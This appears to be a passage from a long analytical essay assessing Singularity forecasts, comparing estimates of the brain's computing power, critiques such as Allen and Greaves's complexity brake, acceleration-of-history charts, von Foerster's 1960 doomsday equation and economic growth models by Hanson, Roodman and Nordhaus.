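Moravec's estimate allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. His figure was for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. It therefore depends on programmers already knowing what each group computes and being able to program it efficiently. They knew this for edge detection and very little else, so the hardware estimate presupposed a solution to part of the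 software problem.

Moravec also checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and counted this as support. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have been about as easy to believe, so the check rules out only very large errors.

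Moravec's estimate also rose over the years. In 1974, he counted switching operations in the brain and got 10¹² per second. For *Mind Children* he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. A decade later he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. The threshold had risen a hundredfold, yet he still expected affordable hardware by about 2030, because the cost of computing had fallen faster than he had assumed. But Grace (2015) reports that by 2009 he thought cost reductions had slowed and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years.

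### Counting connections

Kurzweil multiplied three round numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶

Bostrom estimated the brain's processing power by assuming 10¹¹ neurons, each with 5,000 connections carrying 100 signals per second, and 5 bits of information per signal. That comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second, which he rounded down to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He used this figure as an upper bound and Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ as the lower one.

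A count of this kind treats every signal as a separate calculation that a computer has to copy. Bostrom doubted that a computer would have to copy them all, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a message to stand out from the background noise. He also argued that the retina was unlikely to be more wasteful than the rest of the brain, because it does a simple job that evolution has had good reason to optimise. If anything, the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does most of the higher-level thinking, should have more redundancy.

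Kurzweil had a similar reason to lower his estimate. He described a working model of part of the human auditory system, built by the engineer Lloyd Watts, and wrote that such efficient simulations need about a thousandth of the computation the neurons could theoretically perform. Applied to the whole brain, that ratio would cut his figure to 2 × 10¹³, below Moravec's. He based his dates on the higher figure, which made them later than they might have been.

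Modeling the brain in more detail can raise the estimate just as much. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom described Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to model 10,000 neurons of the cortex in real time, including much of their internal electrical activity. He estimated that simulating the whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

### What an order of magnitude costs in years

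Researchers in the field disagreed even more widely. According to Vinge, a minority at the 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of a human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the machines might be ten orders of magnitude short. Moravec's figures imply that a leading supercomputer in 1992 performed around 10¹⁰ calculations per second, which would put the brain at up to about 10¹³ by the first group's estimate and up to about 10²⁰ by the second's.

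The time needed to close such a gap is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. A factor of ten takes log₂10, or 3.32, doublings. If computing power doubles every 18 months, each order of magnitude takes about five years. A shortfall of three orders of magnitude in 1992 would then close in about 2007, and a shortfall of ten in about 2042. With a doubling every year the dates are 2002 and 2025, and with one every two years they are 2012 and 2058.

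By the same 18-month conversion, the majority's ten to forty years corresponds to two to eight orders of magnitude, so the middle group was hardly more precise than the two extremes. The estimates may not all refer to the same kind of machine, since Moravec's date was for a computer costing $10,000 and the first minority was talking about the largest computer in existence.

Kurzweil is arithmetically correct that errors in the brain estimate barely change the predicted date, and this is a strength of the method. If computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months, underestimating the brain's computing power a hundredfold shifts the date by only seven to ten years.

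But a few years for each order of magnitude add up. Vinge's 25-year window, from 2005 to 2030, covers a difference of five orders of magnitude at 18 months per doubling, but the highest and lowest estimates at the workshop differed by seven. At the 1.7-year doubling time that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, growth of seven orders of magnitude would take almost forty years.

The conversion also assumes that the trend lasts until the threshold is reached. Bostrom trusted Moore's law for only about fifteen years ahead, to 2012, but at a doubling every 18 months his upper bound fell in 2024. Vinge took the most pessimistic estimate as a sign that hardware might level off first and the Singularity might never come, rather than that it would be delayed by fifty years.

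An error of several orders of magnitude matters much more to a claim that the preconditions are already in place than to a distant forecast. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* estimated the 2015 cost of renting as much computing as a brain performs at anywhere from $3 to $1 trillion an hour, depending on whose estimate of the brain one used. It placed the date of parity in "a half-century long haze".

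### The estimates since 2020

The most thorough later estimate came in 2020 from Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, who consulted more than thirty experts. He asked how many floating-point operations per second (additions, multiplications and the like) would be enough to do everything a brain can do, given the right software. In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

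Carlsmith relied most on a count of signals between neurons, as Kurzweil and Bostrom had, but with a much lower firing rate. He thought an average neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, whereas Bostrom had assumed 100 times a second. That change alone would reduce Bostrom's 2.5 × 10¹⁷ to between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵. Carlsmith then allowed 1 to 100 operations for each signal arriving at a connection, and his full range for this method was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

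Carlsmith was more critical of the retina method. A retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It can anticipate movement, signal that something expected has failed to appear, and adjust to different lighting. Artificial neural networks that predict the output of real retinal cells suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, though Carlsmith was very unsure of these numbers. The scaling factor from retina to brain may be anything from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, connections or energy use. Scaled up this way, Moravec's figure gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain, and the neural network figures give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

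The table converts the main estimates into years, taking Moravec's 1998 figure as the baseline and assuming a doubling every 18 months. The units are not quite the same, since some estimates are in instructions and others in signals or floating-point operations.

| Estimate | Method | Operations per second | Effect on the date of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | Switching operations | 10¹² | 10 years earlier |
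| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10¹³ | 5 years earlier |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | Baseline |
| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | Several; "more likely than not" enough | 10¹⁵ | 5 years later |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Connections | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 11 years later |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Connections, upper bound | 10¹⁷ | 15 years later |
| Bostrom, 2005 | Detailed neurons, as in Blue Brain | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 26 years later |
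| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | Under 10 per cent chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 35 years later |

Kurzweil's most recent figure, 10¹⁴ in his 2024 book, matches Moravec's. No estimate has settled the question, and Carlsmith stressed how little anyone knows about how the brain processes information.

The disagreement nevertheless matters much less for the largest companies. The Colossus 2 data centre has a peak speed of about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second, more than every figure in the table. Peak speed overstates its useful performance, because the chips use low-precision numbers and spend much of their time waiting for data. Someone can still argue that the precondition is unmet, but only by assuming that intelligence depends on finer biological detail than any of these estimates includes, or by requiring the hardware to be cheap.

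### Would the software follow?

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought such estimates were irrelevant. Moravec recalled in 2004 that McCarthy believed existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, knowing when hardware will match the brain does not help date human-level AI, because no trend predicts when theoretical breakthroughs will occur.

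Moravec answered with the history of the field, showing in *Power and Presence* (1998) that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computing became far cheaper, but funding fell just as fast, and researchers went from $10 million machines to $10,000 workstations. They were trying to produce intelligence with a hundred-millionth of the power he attributed to a brain. When their machines reached 100 MIPS in the 1990s, programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country. This is decent evidence that hardware had been holding AI back, though it leaves open whether anything else was too.

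Kurzweil's main answer was to copy the brain's design. He expected researchers to begin by cutting dead brains into thin slices and scanning them layer by layer. By around 2030 they would have nanobots, robots the size of blood cells or smaller, and billions of them would travel through the capillaries of a living brain and record every neuron from close up. He expected maps of all the relevant features of the human brain between 2021 and 2030. He defended the pace by pointing to the human genome project. Critics had said at the outset that it would take thousands of years at the speed then possible, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

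He also argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple. Describing one adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, but the genome that builds it holds only about a billion, and about 100 million once the repetition is removed. One short instruction can produce a billion identical or nearly identical circuits. The argument limits how much inborn design there can be, but it is a weaker guide to how long researchers will need to find that design. A short recipe can be very hard to work out from the finished product, and the genome operates inside a living cell that already has the machinery to read it.

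Bostrom needed even less from neuroscience. He pointed to experiments in which one part of the cortex took over another's work. In newborn ferrets whose visual nerves had been rerouted, the auditory cortex became sensitive to visual features, and people blind from an early age used their visual cortex to read Braille. These findings suggested that much of the cortex runs on a few general learning rules. If so, researchers could give a machine those rules, a sensible starting structure and plenty of experience, and let it learn. He offered 2012 as "a wild guess" for when they would know enough to do this.

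Vinge was less sure. In the comments he added to his paper in 2003, Vinge proposed a half-serious law called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. It holds that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware:

E = k·log H

Under this rule, each tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same fixed amount to what software can do, so exponential progress in hardware produces only linear progress in software. A logarithm has no upper limit, so the formula alone would not rule out superhuman software, but it would rule out a runaway driven by steady hardware growth. The law was part of a scenario that Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05*, called "Legacy Software Forever", in which software grows more bloated for less and less benefit, huge projects fail, research in physics and materials flounders as a result, and the hardware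 trend eventually flattens too. He still thought the Singularity was the most likely future short of disaster.

Vinge said two trends would help decide the question: progress on large software projects and progress in applying biological models to massively parallel machines. The second was more useful. In the 2005 talk, he listed neural networks and "programming as an exercise in training/teaching" among the methods for which the hardware might finally be good enough.

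### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published the best-known attack on Kurzweil's argument in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They agreed that a Singularity might happen one day but disputed the 2045 date.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* outlines Allen and Greaves's argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain without fully understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045. Science advances irregularly and does not seem to be speeding up exponentially. Duplicating a brain would still require a model of how its parts behave. In their analogy, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* relays, a bird's complete anatomy does not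 show an engineer how it flies. AI research also seemed far from succeeding by its own methods.

All of this rested on what they called the complexity brake. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance makes the next one harder. They thought the brain was an extreme case because evolution had shaped every structure in it for a particular purpose, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors.

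Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen did not appear to have read the book whose title he was parodying. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints his main arguments. Allen had said that Kurzweil's law was not a physical law and could stop holding. Kurzweil compared it to thermodynamics, where the behaviour of a gas is highly predictable even though no one can predict the path of a single molecule. He also repeated his argument that the genome is too small to hold a separate design for every circuit, so the cortex had to consist of about a billion pattern recognisers built on the same plan.

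The second reply is better. It answers the claim that every structure is unique, but not the claim that understanding gets harder as it goes deeper. The comparison with gases is weak because physicists can derive a gas's behaviour from the random motion of its molecules, while Kurzweil had no comparable derivation for progress in brain science. But AI Impacts pointed out that Allen and Greaves gave no measure of how fast either field was moving or how far it had to go, so their case could not rule out any particular date.

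Kurzweil added that he had never proposed to simulate a whole brain neuron by neuron without understanding it. He wanted brain research to yield methods that engineers could use to speed up AI, "much of which has progressed without significant insight" into how the brain does similar things. In defending this research, he also conceded that AI might advance without it.

### How much of a brain anyone has mapped

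Since then neuroscientists have made great progress on small brains. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, researchers have completed connectomes of a worm and an adult fruit fly. The institute, which Paul Allen founded, also played a leading part in mapping a portion of the mouse visual cortex. *Research Report* (2025), part of a survey of the field, gives neuron counts of about 300 for the worm, 140,000 for the fly, 70 million for a mouse, and 86 billion for a human.

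Mapping has become much cheaper, but far more slowly than Kurzweil expected. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the cost at about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and projects a fall towards $1 by 2030. That would be fourteen halvings in 44 years, or about one every three years, whereas Kurzweil assumed a yearly doubling for brain scanning.

Human labour accounts for most of the cost of mapping a brain's connections. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, for a complete mouse connectome. Running twenty electron microscopes for about five years would cost $200 million to $300 million. Having people then check the computer's tracing of each neuron would add $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. At those rates, checking a human brain would cost at least $8 trillion.

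A wiring map is also only part of what a copy needs, as the bird analogy implies. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) found that nobody had recorded activity across any animal's full brain at the level of single neurons. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025), the survey's launch announcement, describes a widening gap between the size of the connectomes researchers can reconstruct and the activity they can record across them. The survey's researchers think faithful copies of brains with fewer than a million neurons are plausible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. They say the main obstacle is now a shortage of good experimental data, rather than the hardware that the Singularity writers tracked so closely.

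With four years of Kurzweil's third decade left, neuroscientists have not yet mapped a whole mouse brain, which has less than a thousandth as many neurons as a human brain. Allen and Greaves have been much more accurate than Kurzweil about the speed of brain science.

### Trained networks instead of copied brains

They wrongly concluded from this that advanced AI software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Developers instead trained large neural networks on data, without such an understanding. The standard training method, backpropagation, works backwards from each error and slightly adjusts every connection in the network to reduce it. Bostrom had considered this method in 1998 but set it aside because, although it worked for networks of a few thousand neurons, it "doesn't scale well".

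The other two forecasters had described something like the approach that succeeded, though those passages drew less attention than the dates they predicted. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that machines would learn to read in the second decade of the century and could then read all of the world's literature. Moravec expected large computers "at the factory" to process huge training sets and distil the results into programs that smaller machines could run, which is close to how companies now train and distribute AI models. But Kurzweil called copying the brain "the most compelling scenario" and based his date for the software on it.

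The outcome supports the claim that hardware came first. No researcher, however brilliant, got capable AI out of a 1-MIPS machine, and methods that had looked hopeless on small computers worked on very large ones. The outcome also weakens the objection that software would lag indefinitely. As Carlsmith observed, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand, so more hardware produced some of the progress that Allen and Greaves thought could come only from brain science.

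All the estimates in the table concern how fast a computer must run to do what a trained brain does. They leave out the computation needed for the training, which undercuts the use of the brain as the threshold. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from about 5 million games. A person who played ten games a day would need almost 1,400 years to play that many.

A brain working at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years. Colossus 2, at its peak speed, could perform as many in about eleven minutes. If engineers knew how to make a machine learn as efficiently as a child, computing power would have stopped being the obstacle some time ago. The method they use needs far more data than a person ever sees, and they had to reach the amount of computation it requires, which they could not have worked out by counting neurons or synapses.

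Exceeding Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was a poor signal of what machines could do. Systems that could hold a general conversation or write working programs on request appeared more than fifteen years after Blue Gene/L exceeded it.

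## The argument from the acceleration of history

Any date for the Singularity based on the brain depends on a threshold, and estimates of that threshold differ by many orders of magnitude. Kurzweil also made an argument that doesn't require one. He treated the whole history of life and technology as a single process in which the time between major steps keeps shrinking, and inferred that the steps will soon come too fast for people to follow.

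In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil traced the acceleration from the origin of life. The first forms of life took billions of years to develop. During the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main groups of animals appeared, major changes took tens of millions of years. Homo sapiens developed over hundreds of thousands of years, and the first steps in technology, such as fire and sharp-edged tools, took tens of thousands. By AD 1000 a major technical change took only a century or two, and by 2001 it took a few years.

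### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

Kurzweil's 2005 book presents this sequence in a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity". Its milestones run from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis gives the time since each milestone, and the vertical axis gives the time from that milestone to the next. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line that falls from billions of years to a decade or two.

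On a line like this, the gap after each milestone is a roughly constant fraction of the milestone's age. If the fraction is a half and one milestone happened 1,000 years ago, the next ones happened 500, 250, and 125 years ago, and so on. The gaps shrink so fast that infinitely many milestones fit in before the present.

Kevin Drum, who wrote for the *Washington Monthly*, extended Kurzweil's line from the personal computer to his own day, and the Singularity appeared to be happening already. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the writer Kevin Kelly reproduced Drum's version and argued that the chart would have looked the same at almost any time. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, he would have concluded that the Singularity was happening in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but any survivor would do.)

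Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that one can extend a straight line into the future only if the time axis is linear, and that the chart was meant only to show that evolution and technology had accelerated.

He was right about the extension, because a logarithmic axis runs from ten years ago to one year ago to a tenth of a year ago and never reaches the present. But even without an extension, the chart isn't a countdown. If the milestones were converging on 2045, their ages should be measured from that year instead of 2005, which would add 40 years to each. This would make no visible difference to the first mammals, or even to the invention of writing, but it would more than double the age of the personal computer. Only the last few points can help identify the date, and it is too soon to judge how important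 those milestones were.

### Who chose the milestones

People also know much more about recent events than about ancient ones. Someone who listed three milestones from the past ten years, three from the ninety years before that, and three for each further factor of ten would get Kurzweil's straight line however history had gone.

Kurzweil tried to deal with this by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The lists followed much the same line, which is good evidence that he had not simply picked events to suit his thesis. But everyone who drew up a list was looking back from about the same date, so comparing the lists can't remove a bias they shared. Some of the acceleration is certainly real. Early humans made similar stone hand axes for more than a million years, and no modern tool has stayed in use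 for nearly that long.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, had assembled many of those lists himself. In a 2002 paper on the growth of complexity, he combined thirteen of them and fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the combined list. He preferred the S-curve, which implied that the rate of change had already peaked and would now decline. But Kurzweil used the same combined list in his 2005 book as evidence that the fastest change was still to come.

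In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis also estimated how much growth was left. He argued that if all natural growth eventually follows an S-curve, Kurzweil's turning point is roughly where the S-curve starts to fall below the matching exponential. From there, growth can continue by only about another factor of ten. This figure follows from the logistic, the standard S-curve. When a logistic has reached a given fraction of its ceiling, it is below the matching exponential by the same fraction. If people notice the difference once it reaches 10 per cent, the curve is then at a tenth of its ceiling.

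The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show where the ceiling is. Kurzweil's 11,200-fold gain in computing per dollar came after 2005, when he said the turn was beginning. Either computing was far from the point Modis had in mind, or his limit was wrong. Modis had better support from the economy as a whole, since he reported that US output was no longer growing exponentially.

### A rate that doubles every decade

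Kurzweil wrote that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. By his estimate, progress in the twentieth century equaled only about 20 years at the rate of the year 2000, and progress in the twenty-first will equal about 20,000 years at that rate.

To check this, let the rate be 2^(t/10), where t is the number of years since 2000. Adding up the rate over each century gives the total progress, in years at the 2000 rate:

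Twentieth century: (10/ln 2) × (1 − 2⁻¹⁰) ≈ 14 years

Twenty-first century: (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

Kurzweil seems to have counted every year of a decade at the rate reached in its final year. This gives 20 years of progress at the year-2000 rate for the twentieth century and 20,460 for the twenty-first. The ratio is 1,024 whether or not the decades are counted this way, which fits his claim that the twenty-first century would see about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth.

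The harder problem is that progress has no unit of measurement. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil pointed to a chart in the book that does have one. It plots the number of years a new technology takes to spread against ordinary dates. By his figures, the telephone took 35 years from its invention in 1876 to reach a quarter of Americans, and the World Wide Web took seven years from 1991. That is a fivefold increase in speed over 115 years, or one doubling about every 50 years, whereas doubling every decade would have produced a nearly 3,000-fold increase.

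More recent figures support his argument better. The Pew Research Center found that 23 per cent of US adults had used ChatGPT by February 2024, about fifteen months after its release. Compared with the Web, that suggests the speed of adoption doubled every thirteen or fourteen years. But ChatGPT ran on phones and computers that people already owned, whereas telephone companies had to put up wires first.

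Kurzweil also applied the rule to a particular forecast. A Nobel laureate had told him in a debate that self-replicating machines built on the scale of molecules were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they needed a hundred years of work at the current rate, so he expected them in 25 calendar years, or by about 2026. (Adding up the rate continuously gives 30 years.) Nothing like these machines exists yet.

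### The chessboard and the knee

Kurzweil used an old story to explain why people had not noticed the acceleration and why they soon would. In it, the inventor of chess asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and double the number on each square after that. After 32 squares the emperor owes about 4 billion grains, the crop of one large field. After all 64 he owes 18 million trillion, which by Kurzweil's reckoning would require fields covering twice the surface of the Earth. In 2001 he wrote that computers had gone through slightly more than 32 doublings since the Second World War, so the world was just starting on the second half of the board.

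The halfway line has no special mathematical significance, because every square in both halves of the board holds one grain more than all the earlier squares together. The date of the crossing also depends on where the count starts. Kurzweil counted from the first programmable computers, but his price-performance chart includes older machines, and starting in 1910 would move the crossing one or two decades earlier. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who popularized the image, counted from 1958, when the US government began to record information technology as a separate category of investment. Assuming a doubling every eighteen months, they dated the crossing to 2006.

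The other image was the "knee of the curve", where a nearly flat line turns sharply upwards. Kurzweil defined it as "the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable" and wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach it. This is one of his clearest claims that the period leading to the Singularity had already begun.

A blogger, amitp (2005), objected that exponential curves have no knees. If a quantity doubles every year, then:

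2^(t+10) = 1,024 × 2^t

If a quantity doubles every year, moving ten years along its curve multiplies every value by 1,024, so the later stretch looks exactly like the earlier one once the vertical axis is rescaled. On a square chart showing 20 years of this growth, the curve passes 45 degrees about four years before the right-hand edge. This knee falls in 2001 on a chart that ends in 2005 and in 2021 on one that ends in 2025.

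The Technium makes the same objection to the Singularity itself. If the Singularity is the place where an exponential looks vertical, Kelly wrote, it will appear wherever the chart stops. He included drawings by Philip Winston in which the curve turns vertical after 30 years. When Winston extended it by another ten years, the old vertical part became nearly flat and a new one appeared at the edge. Kelly mistook the milestone chart for one with a single logarithmic axis. It has two, so its straight line does not represent exponential growth. But he was right that the point where an exponential seems to turn vertical depends on where the chart ends.

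Kurzweil conceded that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but defended the idea of a knee in the curve by pointing to the growth's effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. When the internet later grew from 10 million to 80 million, the curve had the same shape, but the growth changed ordinary life.

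This is a good reply, because the size of a thing matters as well as its rate of growth. But the turning point then comes from comparing the curve with an outside quantity, in this case the number of potential network users. For machine intelligence, that quantity is presumably the capacity of the human brain, so the argument needs a threshold after all.

Kurzweil's parable of the lily pads also depends on an outside quantity, the size of the lake. The lake's owner sees pads covering less than 1 per cent of the water and goes on holiday. Seven doublings later, the pads have covered the lake and killed the fish. The danger is real because the lake has a definite size, which is also why the lilies then stop growing.

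### Growth that does have a date

Some curves do single out a date. One is the hyperbola, of which Moravec's V = −1/t was a special case:

y = C/(T − t)

Here T is a fixed date and T − t is the time left until it. The quantity y doubles whenever the time left halves, so each doubling takes half the remaining time. If the next doubling takes 20 years, T is 40 years away, and the doublings after it take 10 years, 5 years, and so on, until y becomes infinite at T. An exponential that doubles in 20 years takes another 20 to double again, and it never becomes infinite.

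Exponential and hyperbolic growth are easy to confuse over a short period. Kurzweil wrote that the world would make another 20 years of progress in 14 years, and then the same again in seven. The historian Bess, in *Appendix L*, objected that such a sequence soon becomes absurd. If every step took half as long as the one before, the steps would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil's first two steps happen to look hyperbolic, but if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the steps take about 12½, 6½, 4½ and 3½ years, and they shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total.

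Long before Kurzweil, the American historian Henry Adams tried to find an end date for accelerating history. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, written in 1909, he borrowed the idea of phases from physics, where ice, water and steam are phases of one substance. He supposed that human thought also passes through phases, each lasting the square root of the previous phase's length in years. He put the mechanical phase at 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would then last √300, or about 17½ years, and an "ethereal" phase √17.5, or about four. Thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025.

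Both dates have passed, and the method could not have worked, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. In months, the mechanical phase lasts 3,600, the electric phase 60 and the ethereal phase about eight, so thought reaches its limit in 1905 or 1906. Using centuries instead moves that limit to about 2205.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Mora and Amiot made a much better attempt in *Doomsday* (1960). Biologists usually expect a population to grow more slowly as it gets crowded, because its members compete for food. *Doomsday* supposed that a human population might grow faster as it gets larger, because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, the population follows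 a hyperbola.

They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula had a typical error of 7 per cent, and under it the population became infinite in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. The paper's title gives the day as Friday, 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

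The table compares each population size with the formula's value at the middle of the year when the population reached it. The years for 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion come from Hart (2026), in *News just in*, and those for 5, 6 and 7 billion are the years the United Nations marked at the time.

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1805 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1926 | 2 | 1.9 |
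| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.8 |
| 2011 | 7 | 12 |
| 2022 | 8 | 42 |

For three decades after publication, the actual population was slightly higher than the formula predicted. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993. In October 2026, a month before the predicted date, the population was about 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

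The doubling times show what went wrong. According to Our World in Data (2025), the population took nearly seven centuries to double from a quarter of a billion to half a billion. The doubling from 1 to 2 billion took 121 years, and the next, to 4 billion, took 48. In 1926, with 100 years left to run, the formula implied a doubling in about 50 years, which was almost exactly right. In 1974, with 52 years left, it implied 8 billion by about 2000, but Hart points out that this doubling also took 48 years.

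Once doubling times stop shrinking, T moves later. The population doubling that began in 1974 took 48 years, so a hyperbola fitted to it reaches infinity 96 years after it began, in 2070. If the population then doubled again in 48 years, a new fit would move T to 2118. But demographers expect the population to peak at about 10.3 billion later this century, so the next doubling will probably never happen.

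Commentators disagreed in November 2026 about how seriously to take the original paper. Cohen said that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the formula, but the paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would halve the birth rate and reduce the average family to just over two children. By Hart's figures, annual births have since fallen from 32 to 16 per thousand people, and the average number of children per woman has fallen from five to 2.2.

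Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalled discussing the paper with von Foerster, who had meant it as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that past data can't predict a system able to regulate itself. On that reading, the formula's failure supports his point. It also weakens the case for dating a Singularity from a curve, since people in research and industry respond to what is happening too.

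In a 2019 essay, recorded as SSC Podcast (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander defends the general idea by arguing that the feedback behind the hyperbola was real. More people produced more inventions, which fed more people. The loop broke when richer societies stopped having more children, and it could start again if machines took over the inventing. On this view, the old curve is evidence of what such a loop can do, but it can't be used to predict when a new one will start.

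### Growth modes and economic tests

Hanson read the same long history as a series of separate exponentials. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted a model to estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under fully developed industry. (The world as a whole has grown more slowly than that, because the model treats it as still partly agricultural.)

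Farming sped up economic growth by a factor of about 250, and industry by a factor of about 140. Another speedup of similar size would make the economy double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson noted that each mode of growth had enlarged the economy by a factor of a few hundred before the next appeared, and took this as weak evidence that a new one might arrive within a century.

"Weak" is fair, since the pattern rests on two transitions and the figures for early output are mostly inferred from guesses about population. But the model doesn't have the problem with the knee, because Hanson doesn't claim that growth within a mode gives any sign of the next one. He expected steady growth both shortly before a transition and long before one, so steady growth today would fit either case.

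In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for Open Philanthropy, the economist David Roodman added random shocks to the hyperbolic model so that it gave a range of outcomes. He fitted it to world output over the past 12,000 years, and the median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman did not treat this as a literal forecast, and he noted that recent growth had been slower than the model implied. The population data had shown the same warning sign after the 1960s.

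William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, looked for more direct evidence in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in a journal in 2021. He asked whether cheap computing could speed up the whole economy. An industry contributes to growth roughly in proportion to its size. If computing output grows 40 per cent a year, it adds two percentage points to growth when it makes up 5 per cent of the economy, and would add 20 if it made up half.

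The argument depends on whether people and companies spend a rising share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper. If they do, growth in the whole economy gradually approaches the rapid growth of computing. If they buy the same services for less, slow-growing sectors such as health care and construction hold overall growth back. Nordhaus tested both consumer spending and production. He found some movement in the required direction, notably a rising share of national income going to capital instead of labour, but most of the tests were negative. When he extrapolated the favourable trends, he estimated that the Singularity was around a century away, or longer.

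Nordhaus's test is the best of the historical ones, because he specified in advance what an approaching Singularity should look like in ordinary statistics. Its weakness is that almost all his data came from before AI could do much office work or programming. A large change in how easily machines replace workers would make his extrapolations obsolete, and economic statistics would take a few years to show it. They had not shown it by 2025, when world output grew by about 3 per cent, a rate at which output doubles in 23 years.

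### Recognising a turn from inside

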